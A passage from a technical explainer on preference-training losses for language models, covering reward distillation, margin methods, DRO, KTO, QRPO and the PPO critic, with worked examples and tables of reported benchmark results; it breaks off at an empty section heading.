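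The unknown log Z(x) cancels, as in DPO. For C and B in the example, the target gap is 1, and the loss is zero when C is 1.812 times as likely as B. If training overshoots, the next update narrows the gap. The order of the responses doesn't matter, so the pairs need no labels beyond their scores.

With a finite target, β again controls how far training moves the model from the reference model. The log ratio between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model, has to reach the reward gap divided by β. In the bag-of-words example, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, training stops at the second row of the table, where the chosen sentence is more likely than at the start. With β = 0.1, the same reward gap would take the score of "good" to 5, well beyond the last row. Distillation prevents an infinite gap, but developers can still choose a β too small for the scale of their rewards.

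In practice the method is almost as simple as DPO. Developers can score all the responses once, in parallel, before training starts, and scoring a response is much faster than generating one. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, whereas the implicit reward in DPO comes from the policy itself.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the optimal RLHF policy minimises the distillation loss for any reward function, provided the data covers every possible pair of responses. If the example dataset contains only the pair C and B, zero loss requires C to be 1.812 times as likely as B, but it doesn't constrain the probability of A, which could be 0.99. Adding the pair B and A fixes the second ratio, so that only the optimal probabilities of 0.179 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.529 for C give zero loss. No dataset can cover every pair of a language model's responses, so the outcome depends on how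 the network generalises from the pairs it has.

Sampling new pairs during training reduces the problem. Fisch and colleagues point to REBEL, an algorithm by Zhaolin Gao and others that uses the same squared loss online. If a response from outside the original data becomes likely, the policy soon generates it, and the reward model's score can then be used to correct the policy. This has the same drawback as online DPO.

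### A general loss with two distance measures

NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation turns distillation into a family of losses. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA write the loss as a distance between two numbers:

D[implicit reward gap ‖ η · reward model's gap]

The scale η converts the reward model's units into units of implicit reward, which is useful because one reward model may give scores from 0 to 4 and another from −20 to 20. At the minimum of the loss, the implicit gap equals η times the reward gap, so the optimal policy depends only on the ratio η/β. In the example, η = 2 with β = 1 gives the same policy as η = 1 with β = 0.5, in which C has a probability of 0.801.

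Sun and colleagues consider two distances. One is half the squared difference, as in distillation. The other turns each gap into a preference probability with the function σ and takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities. For C and B, the target probability is σ(1) = 0.731. On average, the KL distance has the same effect as drawing labels at random with the reward model's probabilities and training on them with DPO, but without any wrong labels.

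The two distances treat large gaps very differently. The table gives the strength of the first training update for three pairs that plain DPO treats alike, assuming η is 1.

| Scores of the two responses | DPO | KL distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 8 |
| 9 and 8.9 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 1 |

The pair with nearly equal scores has little effect on training under either distance. With the squared distance, a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate a batch, and training continues to widen the implicit gap until it matches the target. With the KL distance, the update shrinks to 0.018 when the implicit gap is 4 and the target is 8, because the corresponding preference probabilities, 98.2% and 99.97%, are already close. The KL distance therefore seems safer when a reward model gets the direction of large differences right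 but not their exact size.

Setting the target by hand, without a reward model, gives several earlier methods as special cases.

| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinity |
| Conservative DPO | KL | log(c / (1 − c)), the same for every pair |
| Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) | Squared | ½, the same for every pair |
| Reward distillation | Squared | The reward model's gap, times η |

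DPO's place in the table follows from the formula, because an infinite target corresponds to a preference probability of 1. The KL divergence then reduces to −log σ(implicit gap), which is the DPO loss.

IPO has a finite target, but using the same one for every pair creates inconsistencies. Suppose the target is 1 and the data contain B over A and C over B. IPO can satisfy both by putting C two units above A. Adding the comparison C over A fits the same ranking, but it sets a target of 1 for a gap that the other two targets put at 2. The best compromise puts C 1.33 units above A, so extra evidence that C is better shrinks the gap. Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. Distillation avoids the conflict because the reward model's gaps are 1 for each adjacent pair and 2 for C over A, which is their sum.

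Sun and colleagues also include SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token as the implicit reward. The match is loose because it assumes a reference model whose log probability is proportional to response length, and they acknowledge that no valid probability distribution has this property. Using such a reference model would also subtract a multiple of the length from the log probability, whereas SimPO divides by the length.

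The formula also works for more than two responses. For A, B and C, the KL version turns the rewards into shares of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 and trains the policy so that its implicit rewards produce the same shares. When the current policy generates the responses, the squared version gives the same update as RLOO, a reinforcement learning method without a critic.

### Margins instead of targets

Margin methods keep the DPO loss but subtract a number m from the implicit gap:

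margin loss = −log σ(implicit gap − m)

In DPO with an offset, a method by Amini and others, the reward model supplies both the label and the margin, m (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*). A pair with a larger difference in scores has a larger m. A margin works differently from a target in distillation, though the two methods look similar. The table gives the strength of the update for C over B as the implicit gap grows. Negative numbers mean the update narrows the gap.

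| Implicit gap so far | DPO | DPO with a margin of 1 | KL distance, target 1 | Squared distance, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −3 |

The margin makes every update stronger, and the update never reaches zero. With one label per pair, the loss is still lowest when the reward gap is infinite, so the margin does not fix this defect in DPO. It does change how much each pair influences training, which can matter a great deal in a short run.

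Chittepu and colleagues derive margins without a reward model or numerical ratings, which annotators tend to give inconsistently. Annotators instead compare two preference pairs and decide which preference is stronger. The policy's implicit reward gap on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. The two pairs can come from different prompts, since a gap does not depend on a prompt's unknown constant. To keep training stable, they limit the margins to a fixed range and compute them with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

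The idea was tested on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by judge models. A larger reward model then compared each trained policy with one trained by plain DPO.

| How the loss uses preference strength | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% |
| Difference in ratings as a weight on the DPO loss | 53.7% |
| Difference in ratings as the margin | 61.3% |
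| Comparisons of randomly drawn preference pairs | 62.4% |
| Comparisons selected so that every pair is the stronger one equally often | 57.8% |

Most of the gain came from letting the margin vary between pairs, and the ratings worked about as well as the comparisons for setting it. The comparisons had a clearer advantage in a smaller test with 5,000 preferences annotated by GPT-4.1-mini, reaching 62.2% against 56.9% for the ratings. The reward model used to judge these tests was trained on the same dataset and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

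Other methods derive the margin from the policy's implicit gap, but they differ in which pairs get a large one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, treat a small implicit gap as a sign of a doubtful label. Their method, γ-PO, distributes the margins across the dataset, giving larger ones to pairs with larger gaps, and uses a penalty to keep the margins from becoming too unequal. They show that this resembles label smoothing with a higher assumed error rate for pairs the policy can barely separate.

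*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) treats a small or negative gap as a sign that the policy has not yet learned the label. It adds a margin only to pairs whose gap is below the batch average, and the margin grows exponentially with the shortfall. The idea of using a batch average comes from reward model training. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) subtracts the batch's average gap in the reward model's loss for pairs below that average.

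A policy's own gap cannot settle this disagreement, because a pair with a doubtful label can look identical to one the policy hasn't learned. A reward model's scores can help distinguish them. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly and the scores are 9 and 8.9, the label may well be arbitrary, but if they are 9 and 1, the policy probably has something to learn.

Both papers nevertheless report gains over SimPO. γ-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the uncorrected rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. AMaPO raised the corrected rate from 22.0% to 26.4% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and from 44.7% to 46.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Deng and colleagues conclude that every component of their margin is necessary, but their results for the instruction-tuned model contradict this. Removing the exponential scaling raised the win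 rate to 47.1%, and removing the rule that sets some margins to zero raised it to 48.6%, although scores on a second benchmark fell.

Deng and colleagues also argue that these methods succeed to the extent that the policy learns to rank chosen responses above rejected ones. The experiments by Chittepu and colleagues are evidence against this. Their version with equal representation ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the version with random comparisons, yet it produced worse responses. It was more accurate on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones. Ranking accuracy weights both kinds equally, but mistakes on strong preferences do more damage to the quality of the text.

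None of these three studies of policy training compares its margins with distillation from a reward model, but they suggest that a finite target alone is not enough. Sun, Wu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues together compare DPO and IPO on six combinations of model and training setup, and IPO had the lower length-corrected win rate in five. If distillation has an advantage, it probably comes from tailoring the target to each pair.

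### Training against several reward models

A distilled policy inherits the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues propose pessimistic distillation, which scores policies under a family of plausible reward models and selects the one with the highest worst-case score. A policy's score under each reward model is its average reward minus both the reference model's average reward and the usual KL penalty. Subtracting the reference model's average removes each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

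Suppose a second reward model agrees with the first about A and B in the example but gives C a score of 0 instead of 2. The best worst-case policy gives A a probability of 0.304, B 0.496 and C 0.2. B gains probability because both reward models score it above A. C stays at 0.2 because any change would be a mistake under one of them. If the family of reward models is too small, every member may be wrong in the same way, and if it is too varied, the policy can hardly move from the reference model.

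For training, Fisch and colleagues derive a supervised loss:

pessimistic loss = (smallest distillation loss across the family) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence is the reverse of the one in the RLHF objective. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows when the policy almost stops giving responses that the reference model would give. The term is useful even with a single reward model, because it limits the movement of probability to responses outside the data. With only the pair C and B in the dataset, a small γ leaves the probability of A at 0.5 and splits the rest into 0.178 for B and 0.322 for C. Adding the same term to ordinary DPO also gives a finite optimum, but with the same gap for every pair, as in IPO.

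The derivation of the pessimistic loss has a gap. It swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only if the family of reward models also contains every average of its members. With just the two reward models above, the derivation selects the optimal policy for the second, which gives C a probability of 0.132. Under the first reward model, that policy scores −0.020 once the penalty is included, slightly worse than the reference model. The true worst-case optimum scores 0.098 under both. In practice, the loss trains the policy on each batch towards whichever reward model the policy already matches best, and the pessimism comes from the KL term. Whether this helps has to be tested experimentally.

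### Tests on biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference data that they deliberately biased by length. To measure success exactly, they first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the data. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs with a clear difference in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the sets with the lowest shares, a policy could easily learn to favour short summaries, even though the oracle tended to prefer longer ones.

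For each training set they compared DPO and IPO with several methods of their own:

- distillation from one reward model, trained on the same biased pairs
- the same with the extra KL term
- DPO with the extra KL term
- pessimistic distillation from five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time

All the models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Fisch and colleagues tuned β separately for each method and level of bias, then compared the average oracle reward of new summaries with that of summaries from the policy before preference training.

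Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins, and distillation from the family of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, and it again beat DPO and IPO by a significant margin. DPO with the extra KL term showed no advantage over the distillation methods, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the reward model's targets and less from the extra KL term.

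The five-model family succeeded because, when the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones, which were closer to the oracle. But Fisch and colleagues could build those subsets only because they knew that length was the problem. When they formed a family from different training checkpoints of one reward model, they found no gain. The method will probably help less when developers do not know how their data are biased. The oracle also started from the same network as the distilled reward models, which may have made its preferences easier to recover than people's preferences would be.

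On data without an artificial bias, the differences almost disappeared. Fisch and colleagues trained policies on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distillation from one reward model against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
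| Distillation from five reward models against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distillation from one reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Distillation from five reward models against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Fisch and colleagues describe the improvement as modest but consistent, though distillation from one reward model exactly tied with DPO in the direct comparison. The main reason to use distillation is that, when the preference data is biased, a reward model can smooth out some of the errors that DPO would push to extremes.

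Even with a perfect reward model, these losses depend only on the difference between scores, not on their level, so they can't use a prompt that has only one scored response.

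## Learning from single scored responses and the value function this requires

Much of the feedback that developers can collect rates a single response, as when a chatbot user sees one answer and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Richemond and colleagues argue that such records are far more plentiful than preference pairs, which usually come from paid raters. They also expect pairs to become harder to label as models improve, because raters will have to choose between two strong responses.

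With only one response, there is nothing to subtract, so the soft value stays in the equation. Suppose the only record from the three-response example is that C scored 2. If the soft value is 1.027, C is a good response and should become e^0.973 = 2.65 times as likely. If the prompt instead had much better responses and a soft value of 3, C should become only e^(−1) = 0.37 times as likely. Because the score is the same in both cases, the loss needs an estimate of the soft value to set the right target.

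### The DRO loss

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the framework that Richemond and colleagues propose, makes the soft value a second unknown and fits it together with the policy:

DRO loss = ½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]²

This resembles the squared loss for reward distillation, with V(x) in place of the second response. The residual, the quantity in square brackets, is zero for every response when the policy is optimal and V(x) is the soft value.

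Richemond and colleagues prove that no other combination of policy and value has zero loss, provided the dataset covers every response the reference model can give. If all the residuals are zero, the policy must be π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x)) / β). These probabilities sum to one only when V(x) is the soft value. Training can therefore treat the policy and the value as independent unknowns, without enforcing the relation between them.

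A dataset with one response per prompt falls far short of the theorem's condition. If C is the only response to x, the untrained policy has zero loss when V(x) = 2. Because the value already accounts for the whole reward, the policy learns nothing. DRO avoids this only if the value network can't memorise each prompt's score and instead learns from many prompts what score to expect. A network trained on many hard mathematics questions can predict a low value for a new one, and a decent answer then gets a positive residual.

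Several responses to the same prompt make the problem easier, because they all share the same V(x). Richemond and colleagues show that if V(x) always takes its best value for the current policy, the loss becomes half the variance of r − β log(π / π_ref) across the prompt's responses. For two responses, this equals the reward distillation loss up to a constant factor. Their experiments use UltraFeedback, which has several rated responses per prompt, so they don't test the method on data with only one response per prompt.

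### Training the policy and the value network together

DRO-V, the practical algorithm, uses one network for the policy and another for the value. For each record in a batch it computes the residual, then makes two updates:

- The value network's output for the prompt moves up if the residual is positive and down if it is negative.
- The log probability of the response does the same, in proportion to the residual.

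At the start of training the log ratio is zero, so the residual is the reward minus the predicted value. Whether training makes a middling response such as B more or less likely therefore depends on the predicted value. If the value network predicts 0.7, B has a residual of 0.3 and training makes it more likely. With the correct value of 1.027, the residual is −0.027 and training makes B slightly less likely.

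For a given policy, the best prediction is the average of r − β log(π / π_ref) over the responses in the dataset. If those responses came from the reference model, this average is 0.7 at the start and 1.027 when the policy is optimal. A PPO critic's target has the same values at those two points, but it is averaged over the current policy's responses instead of a fixed dataset.

DRO-V's penalty for moving away from the reference model also differs from the KL divergence penalty in RLHF. Expanding the square in DRO-V's loss gives a penalty on the squared log ratio, averaged over the dataset. The gradient of this penalty matches that of the KL divergence only when the responses come from the current policy.

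### Why a wrong value changes the solution

In PPO, a poor prediction from the critic adds noise to the updates but leaves their average unchanged. Richemond and colleagues' central point is that a poor value estimate in DRO can change the average update, because DRO learns from responses that don't come from the current policy.

For a policy with one adjustable number per response, the value's contribution to the average update of C's number is −V(x) × (C's share of the dataset − C's probability under the policy). When the policy generates the data, the difference is zero, so V(x) has no effect on the average update. If the policy gives C a probability of 0.2 but C makes up 80% of the dataset, the difference is 0.6. Using V(x) = 0.7 instead of 1.027 then adds 0.6 × 0.327 = 0.196 to the average update.

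The error doesn't disappear as training goes on. With V(x) fixed at 0.7, zero loss would require probabilities of 0.248 for A, 0.405 for B and 0.734 for C. These sum to 1.387, so no policy can have them. Training settles on a compromise, which favours whichever responses are common in the dataset:

| Source of the responses | Shares of A, B and C in the data | Policy when V(x) is fixed at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
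| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.45 |
| A model that mostly answers C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.16, 0.23, 0.61 |
| Optimal policy | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |

With the correct value, all three datasets lead to the policy in the last row. With the wrong value, the first dataset gives a policy that puts too little probability on C, and the second gives one that puts too much. The last dataset still leads to the correct policy, because at the optimum its responses have the same distribution as the policy's.

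Richemond and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If V is a fixed estimate, π_V the policy trained with it and μ(y | x) each response's share of the data, then

|log(π_V(y | x) / π_opt(y | x))| ≤ (2 / β) · max |(V_best(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y | x) / μ(y | x))|

where V_best is the best prediction for the policy π_V and the maximum runs over all responses. The bound shrinks if the value is accurate or if the data resemble the trained policy's responses, and either is enough. It also grows as β falls, so a weak penalty calls for a more accurate value.

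### Sharing one value between prompts

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and others introduced in 2024, learns from single responses without a value network. Each response has only a label, good or bad. Leaving aside optional weights for the two kinds of label, the losses are:

loss for a good response = 1 − σ(β(log(π / π_ref) − z))

loss for a bad response = 1 − σ(β(z − log(π / π_ref)))

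The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The design comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Training computes z from a whole batch, so all prompts in the batch share the same value. According to Richemond and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that the partition function is the same for every prompt.

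The assumption fails when some prompts get higher scores than others. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0, 1 and 2, and those to another score 10, 11 and 12. When β is 1, the prompts' soft values are 1.027 and 11.027. In a squared loss with a shared value of 6.027, even the worst response to the second prompt has a target of 3.97, while the best response to the first has a target of −4.03. Training would then favour responses to easy prompts instead of good responses.

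Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on two sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models. For KTO, they labelled a response as good if its score was above the batch average. Google's PaLM 2 judged the outputs.

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting policy | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting policy | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

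KTO's β was chosen by a search over three values, while DRO-V used a default of 1. That default was the best of the same three values for DRO-V, so the lack of a search did not put it at a disadvantage.

The advantage was smaller for the larger model, and the value network may explain only part of it. In shorter runs on the 770M model, Richemond and colleagues varied the design and measured each version's win rate against the starting policy:

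| | One value for all prompts | Values that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy and value networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Letting the value vary by prompt added 4.5 points to the win rate when the networks were separate. But the version with a single value for all prompts had a higher win rate than KTO's 67.5%, even though it trained for only a quarter as long as the full runs. Much of DRO-V's advantage may therefore come from using the scores, which KTO reduces to two labels. A single value may also do little harm on UltraFeedback because its ratings follow an absolute scale. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model would be a harder test of a single value because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

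Using a separate value network roughly doubles the memory needed for trainable models, but performance fell by about 15 to 21 points when the policy and value function shared one network. Richemond and colleagues also tested DRO-P, which has no value network and replaces the variance across a prompt's responses with the variance across a batch of different prompts. DRO-P improved on the starting policy but did worse than DRO-V.

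### Estimating the soft value from other responses

Methods that drop the value network without assuming that all prompts have the same value get information about each prompt by scoring other responses to it.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, use responses that are already in the dataset. They object that training a policy and a value network together is unstable and that errors in the value bias the policy. Their method, reward partitioning, estimates the partition function by adding up the dataset's responses to the prompt:

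estimated Z(x) = sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over the recorded responses

It then takes β log of this sum as a fixed value and trains only the policy, with the same squared residual as DRO.

The formula is exact if the dataset contains every possible response. If the example dataset contains only B and C, the estimate is 0.815 + 1.478 = 2.293 instead of 2.793. The target probabilities become 0.356 for B and 0.644 for C, which leaves zero for A. Any missing response gets a target of zero, because dividing by the sum over recorded responses makes the recorded targets add up to one. If only one response is recorded, its target probability is 1 whatever its reward, so the method needs several scored responses per prompt.

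For a language model, the recorded responses together account for almost none of the sum, because any particular response of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability under the reference model. The loss therefore trains the policy to reproduce the recorded responses, with preference for those that score higher. With so few responses, the method is closer to supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward than to the approximation of the optimal policy that Faye and colleagues describe. They report that it outperformed supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DRO after training on UltraFeedback. That is plausible, since imitating a dataset's best responses can work well, but it isn't evidence that the estimate of Z is accurate.

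A*-PO, which Brantley and others proposed in 2025, samples responses from the reference model instead. Before training, it generates several responses to each prompt, scores them and computes

estimated soft value = β log(average of exp(r / β))

The average needs no weights, because likely responses already appear more often in the sample. Training then uses the stored value in the squared loss. The policy generates one new response per prompt for each update, so the data are on-policy and an error in the stored value does not shift the average update. A wrong value therefore harms A*-PO less than DRO, but A*-PO cannot train on a fixed dataset as DRO does.

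### How many samples the estimate needs

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate how many reference responses a direct estimate could require. They assume that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When β is 0.1, the average is over exp(10r), so a response one standard deviation better than another counts 22,026 times as much. The relative error of the estimated Z from n samples is

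√((exp(1 / β²) − 1) / n)

To bring this down to 100%, n must be about e^100. Matrenok and colleagues give the figure as roughly 10^40, although e^100 is closer to 3 × 10^43, and both are far too large to be practical.

The formula describes random error in very large samples, but with realistic sample sizes the main problem is that the estimate is too low. If the mean reward is 0, the correct soft value is 5. Most of Z comes from responses with rewards around 10, which practically never appear in a sample. The estimate averages about 1.3 with ten samples and would average only about 3.5 with a million.

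The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A real reward model may never give a score ten standard deviations above the mean, in which case the rare responses that cause the error don't exist. Sampling works much better when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the soft value is 0.839. Eight samples with at least one correct answer give an estimate between 0.792 and 1. The estimate is far off only when all eight answers are wrong, which happens 17% of the time and makes the estimate 0. Direct estimation is therefore reasonable for tasks with checkable answers but risky for open-ended reward scores with a weak penalty.

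### Using quantiles to make Z known

Matrenok and colleagues propose Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which avoids estimating Z by replacing a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9.

If the original scores are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The partition function depends only on this distribution, because it is the average of exp(reward / β) over reference responses. For an even spread, the average is an elementary integral:

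Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t / β) dt = β(exp(1 / β) − 1)

The soft value is β log Z for every prompt, which is 0.77 when β is 0.1 and 0.95 when β is 0.01. KTO assumes that all prompts share a partition function, whereas QRPO transforms the rewards so that they do. For small β, β log Z is almost exactly 1 + β log β, and this gives the loss used in training:

QRPO loss = [quantile reward − 1 − β log β − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]²

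The loss is zero when the probability of a response has changed by a factor of (1 / β) · exp(−(1 − quantile) / β):

| Quantile reward | Factor when β = 0.1 | Factor when β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 2 × 10^(−20) |

Under the training target, no response becomes more than 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference model. When β is 0.1, training raises the probability of the reference model's best 23% of responses and lowers the probability of the rest. When β is 0.01, it raises the probability of only the top 5%. The resulting policy is close to choosing the best of 1/β + 1 samples from the reference model, which is 11 samples when β is 0.1.

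Before training, developers sample between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, score them and calculate the fraction that each training response matches or beats. This fraction is a rough estimate of the response's true quantile. With ten reference responses and a true quantile of 0.9, its standard error is 0.095. But the estimate is correct on average, and a squared loss fits the average of noisy targets, so the errors tend to cancel across prompts. The logarithm of an estimated Z is biased in one direction when samples are small, so its errors don't cancel in the same way.

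QRPO's quantiles compare a response with the reference model's responses to the same prompt, although Matrenok and colleagues describe the method as learning from absolute rewards, in contrast to methods that compare responses. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the quantiles unchanged, so QRPO can use a Bradley-Terry reward model whose zero point varies between prompts. But quantiles don't preserve the size of the differences between scores, so the best response to a prompt gets a reward near 1 whether it is barely or vastly better than the others. Matrenok and colleagues show that developers can apply a further function to the quantile and still compute Z exactly. This could give the rewards a chosen distribution, such as a normal distribution, but it would be the same for every prompt.

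The simple formula also fails when rewards take only a few values. In the three-response example, the quantile rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When β is 1, the formula gives Z = 1.718 instead of the correct 2.036, so the targets would sum to 1.185 rather than 1. Matrenok and colleagues calculate Z separately for such cases, using the estimated frequency of each reward. Even with the right Z, quantile rewards work poorly for right-or-wrong tasks. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, a wrong answer has a quantile reward of 0.99 and a correct one has 1, so the signal is weakest on the hardest problems.

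### Tests of QRPO on chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL (the squared loss on reward differences). They trained 225 models with each method, starting from versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. The responses in Magpie-Air come from a stronger Llama model. All methods used the same reward model, ArmoRM. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

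| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every column, but its lead over SimPO was at most 2.8 points. Without the length correction, it had the highest win rate with Llama but had a lower one than DPO and SimPO on Magpie-Air with Mistral.

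These results required only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. In a separate test on Magpie-Air with Llama, performance kept improving with more reference scores when the training responses came from the reference model itself. When they came from the stronger model, one to three reference scores were nearly enough, because most of the training responses scored higher than almost all of the reference model's responses.

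Many of the best models were trained with very small values of β, and the strongest chat results used 0.0003. At that setting, training lowers the probability of all but the top 0.2% of the reference model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets should prevent the drift of probability towards unseen responses that affects DPO, but they acknowledge that training with such small values of β depends on this drift. Lowering the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones happens to make still better ones more likely. In some runs, the model improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. With β = 0.1, training on preference data from the stronger model made chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. Matrenok and colleagues recommend larger values of β over several rounds for developers who train one model on many tasks.

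The coding test used LeetCode programming problems, with the share of test cases a program passed as its reward.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the information that other methods lose when they turn pass rates into preferences. REBEL's result doesn't fit this explanation, because REBEL trains on the size of the difference in pass rates yet did worse than DPO, which uses only their order. Neither method uses the level of the scores (a pair with pass rates of 0% and 20% counts the same as one with 80% and 100%), so that can't explain why REBEL did worse. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, with reported variation of 1.0 and 1.4 points, so it is suggestive at best.

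The evidence on length bias favours reward scores over preference labels, but not single responses over pairs. Matrenok and colleagues measured how strongly the implicit reward rose with response length for the best Llama model from each method on Magpie-Air. It rose clearly for DPO and SimPO, which use preference labels, even though SimPO's responses were shorter overall. The trend was much weaker for both methods that use reward scores, QRPO, which learns from single responses, and REBEL, which learns from pairs. This is probably because ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract length bias, and methods that use its scores directly keep this correction better than methods that use only labels.

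On the other dataset, UltraFeedback, the length correction lowered the win rate of the QRPO version of Llama from 65.6% to 49.8%, by far the largest drop in the study. This suggests that the model's responses were unusually long, so a weak link between length and implicit reward on one dataset does not guarantee short answers on another.

The study leaves out KTO, which had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier work, and DRO, which has no public implementation. Without a comparison to DRO, it doesn't show whether quantiles work better than a learned value network.

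### QRPO in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025) describes a large-scale use of QRPO, to align the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of a family of open multilingual models. The models come from the Swiss AI Initiative, which also supported the research on QRPO. The finished models did well on cultural knowledge but were weaker at mathematics and coding. The developers note that most competing models had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a step they had not yet applied to Apertus.

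For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents extensive tuning of offline DPO, online DPO, and combinations of the two. At least part of the newer models' preference training therefore returned to comparing pairs of responses.

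## How a critic works in PPO

The critic in PPO predicts a value at every token, while the value network in DRO predicts one per prompt. If PPO only subtracted the critic's predictions from the reward, errors in them would just add noise. But most versions of PPO also bootstrap, using the critic's later predictions in place of part of the reward, so a wrong prediction can push the policy in the wrong direction.

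### One training step

PPO repeats the same steps for each batch of prompts:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores the finished responses. In mathematics and programming, a checker often replaces the reward model and gives, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The critic reads each response and predicts a value for the prompt and for every prefix after it.
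4. The training program turns the scores and values into an advantage for each token and a target for each of the critic's predictions.
5. The policy's update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The critic's update moves its predictions towards their targets.

Developers usually split a batch into several smaller ones and make an update on each. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, write the policy's objective as the average over tokens of

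min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops growing once the probability falls to 0.08. This keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. The critic affects the policy only through A.

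### Turning values into advantages

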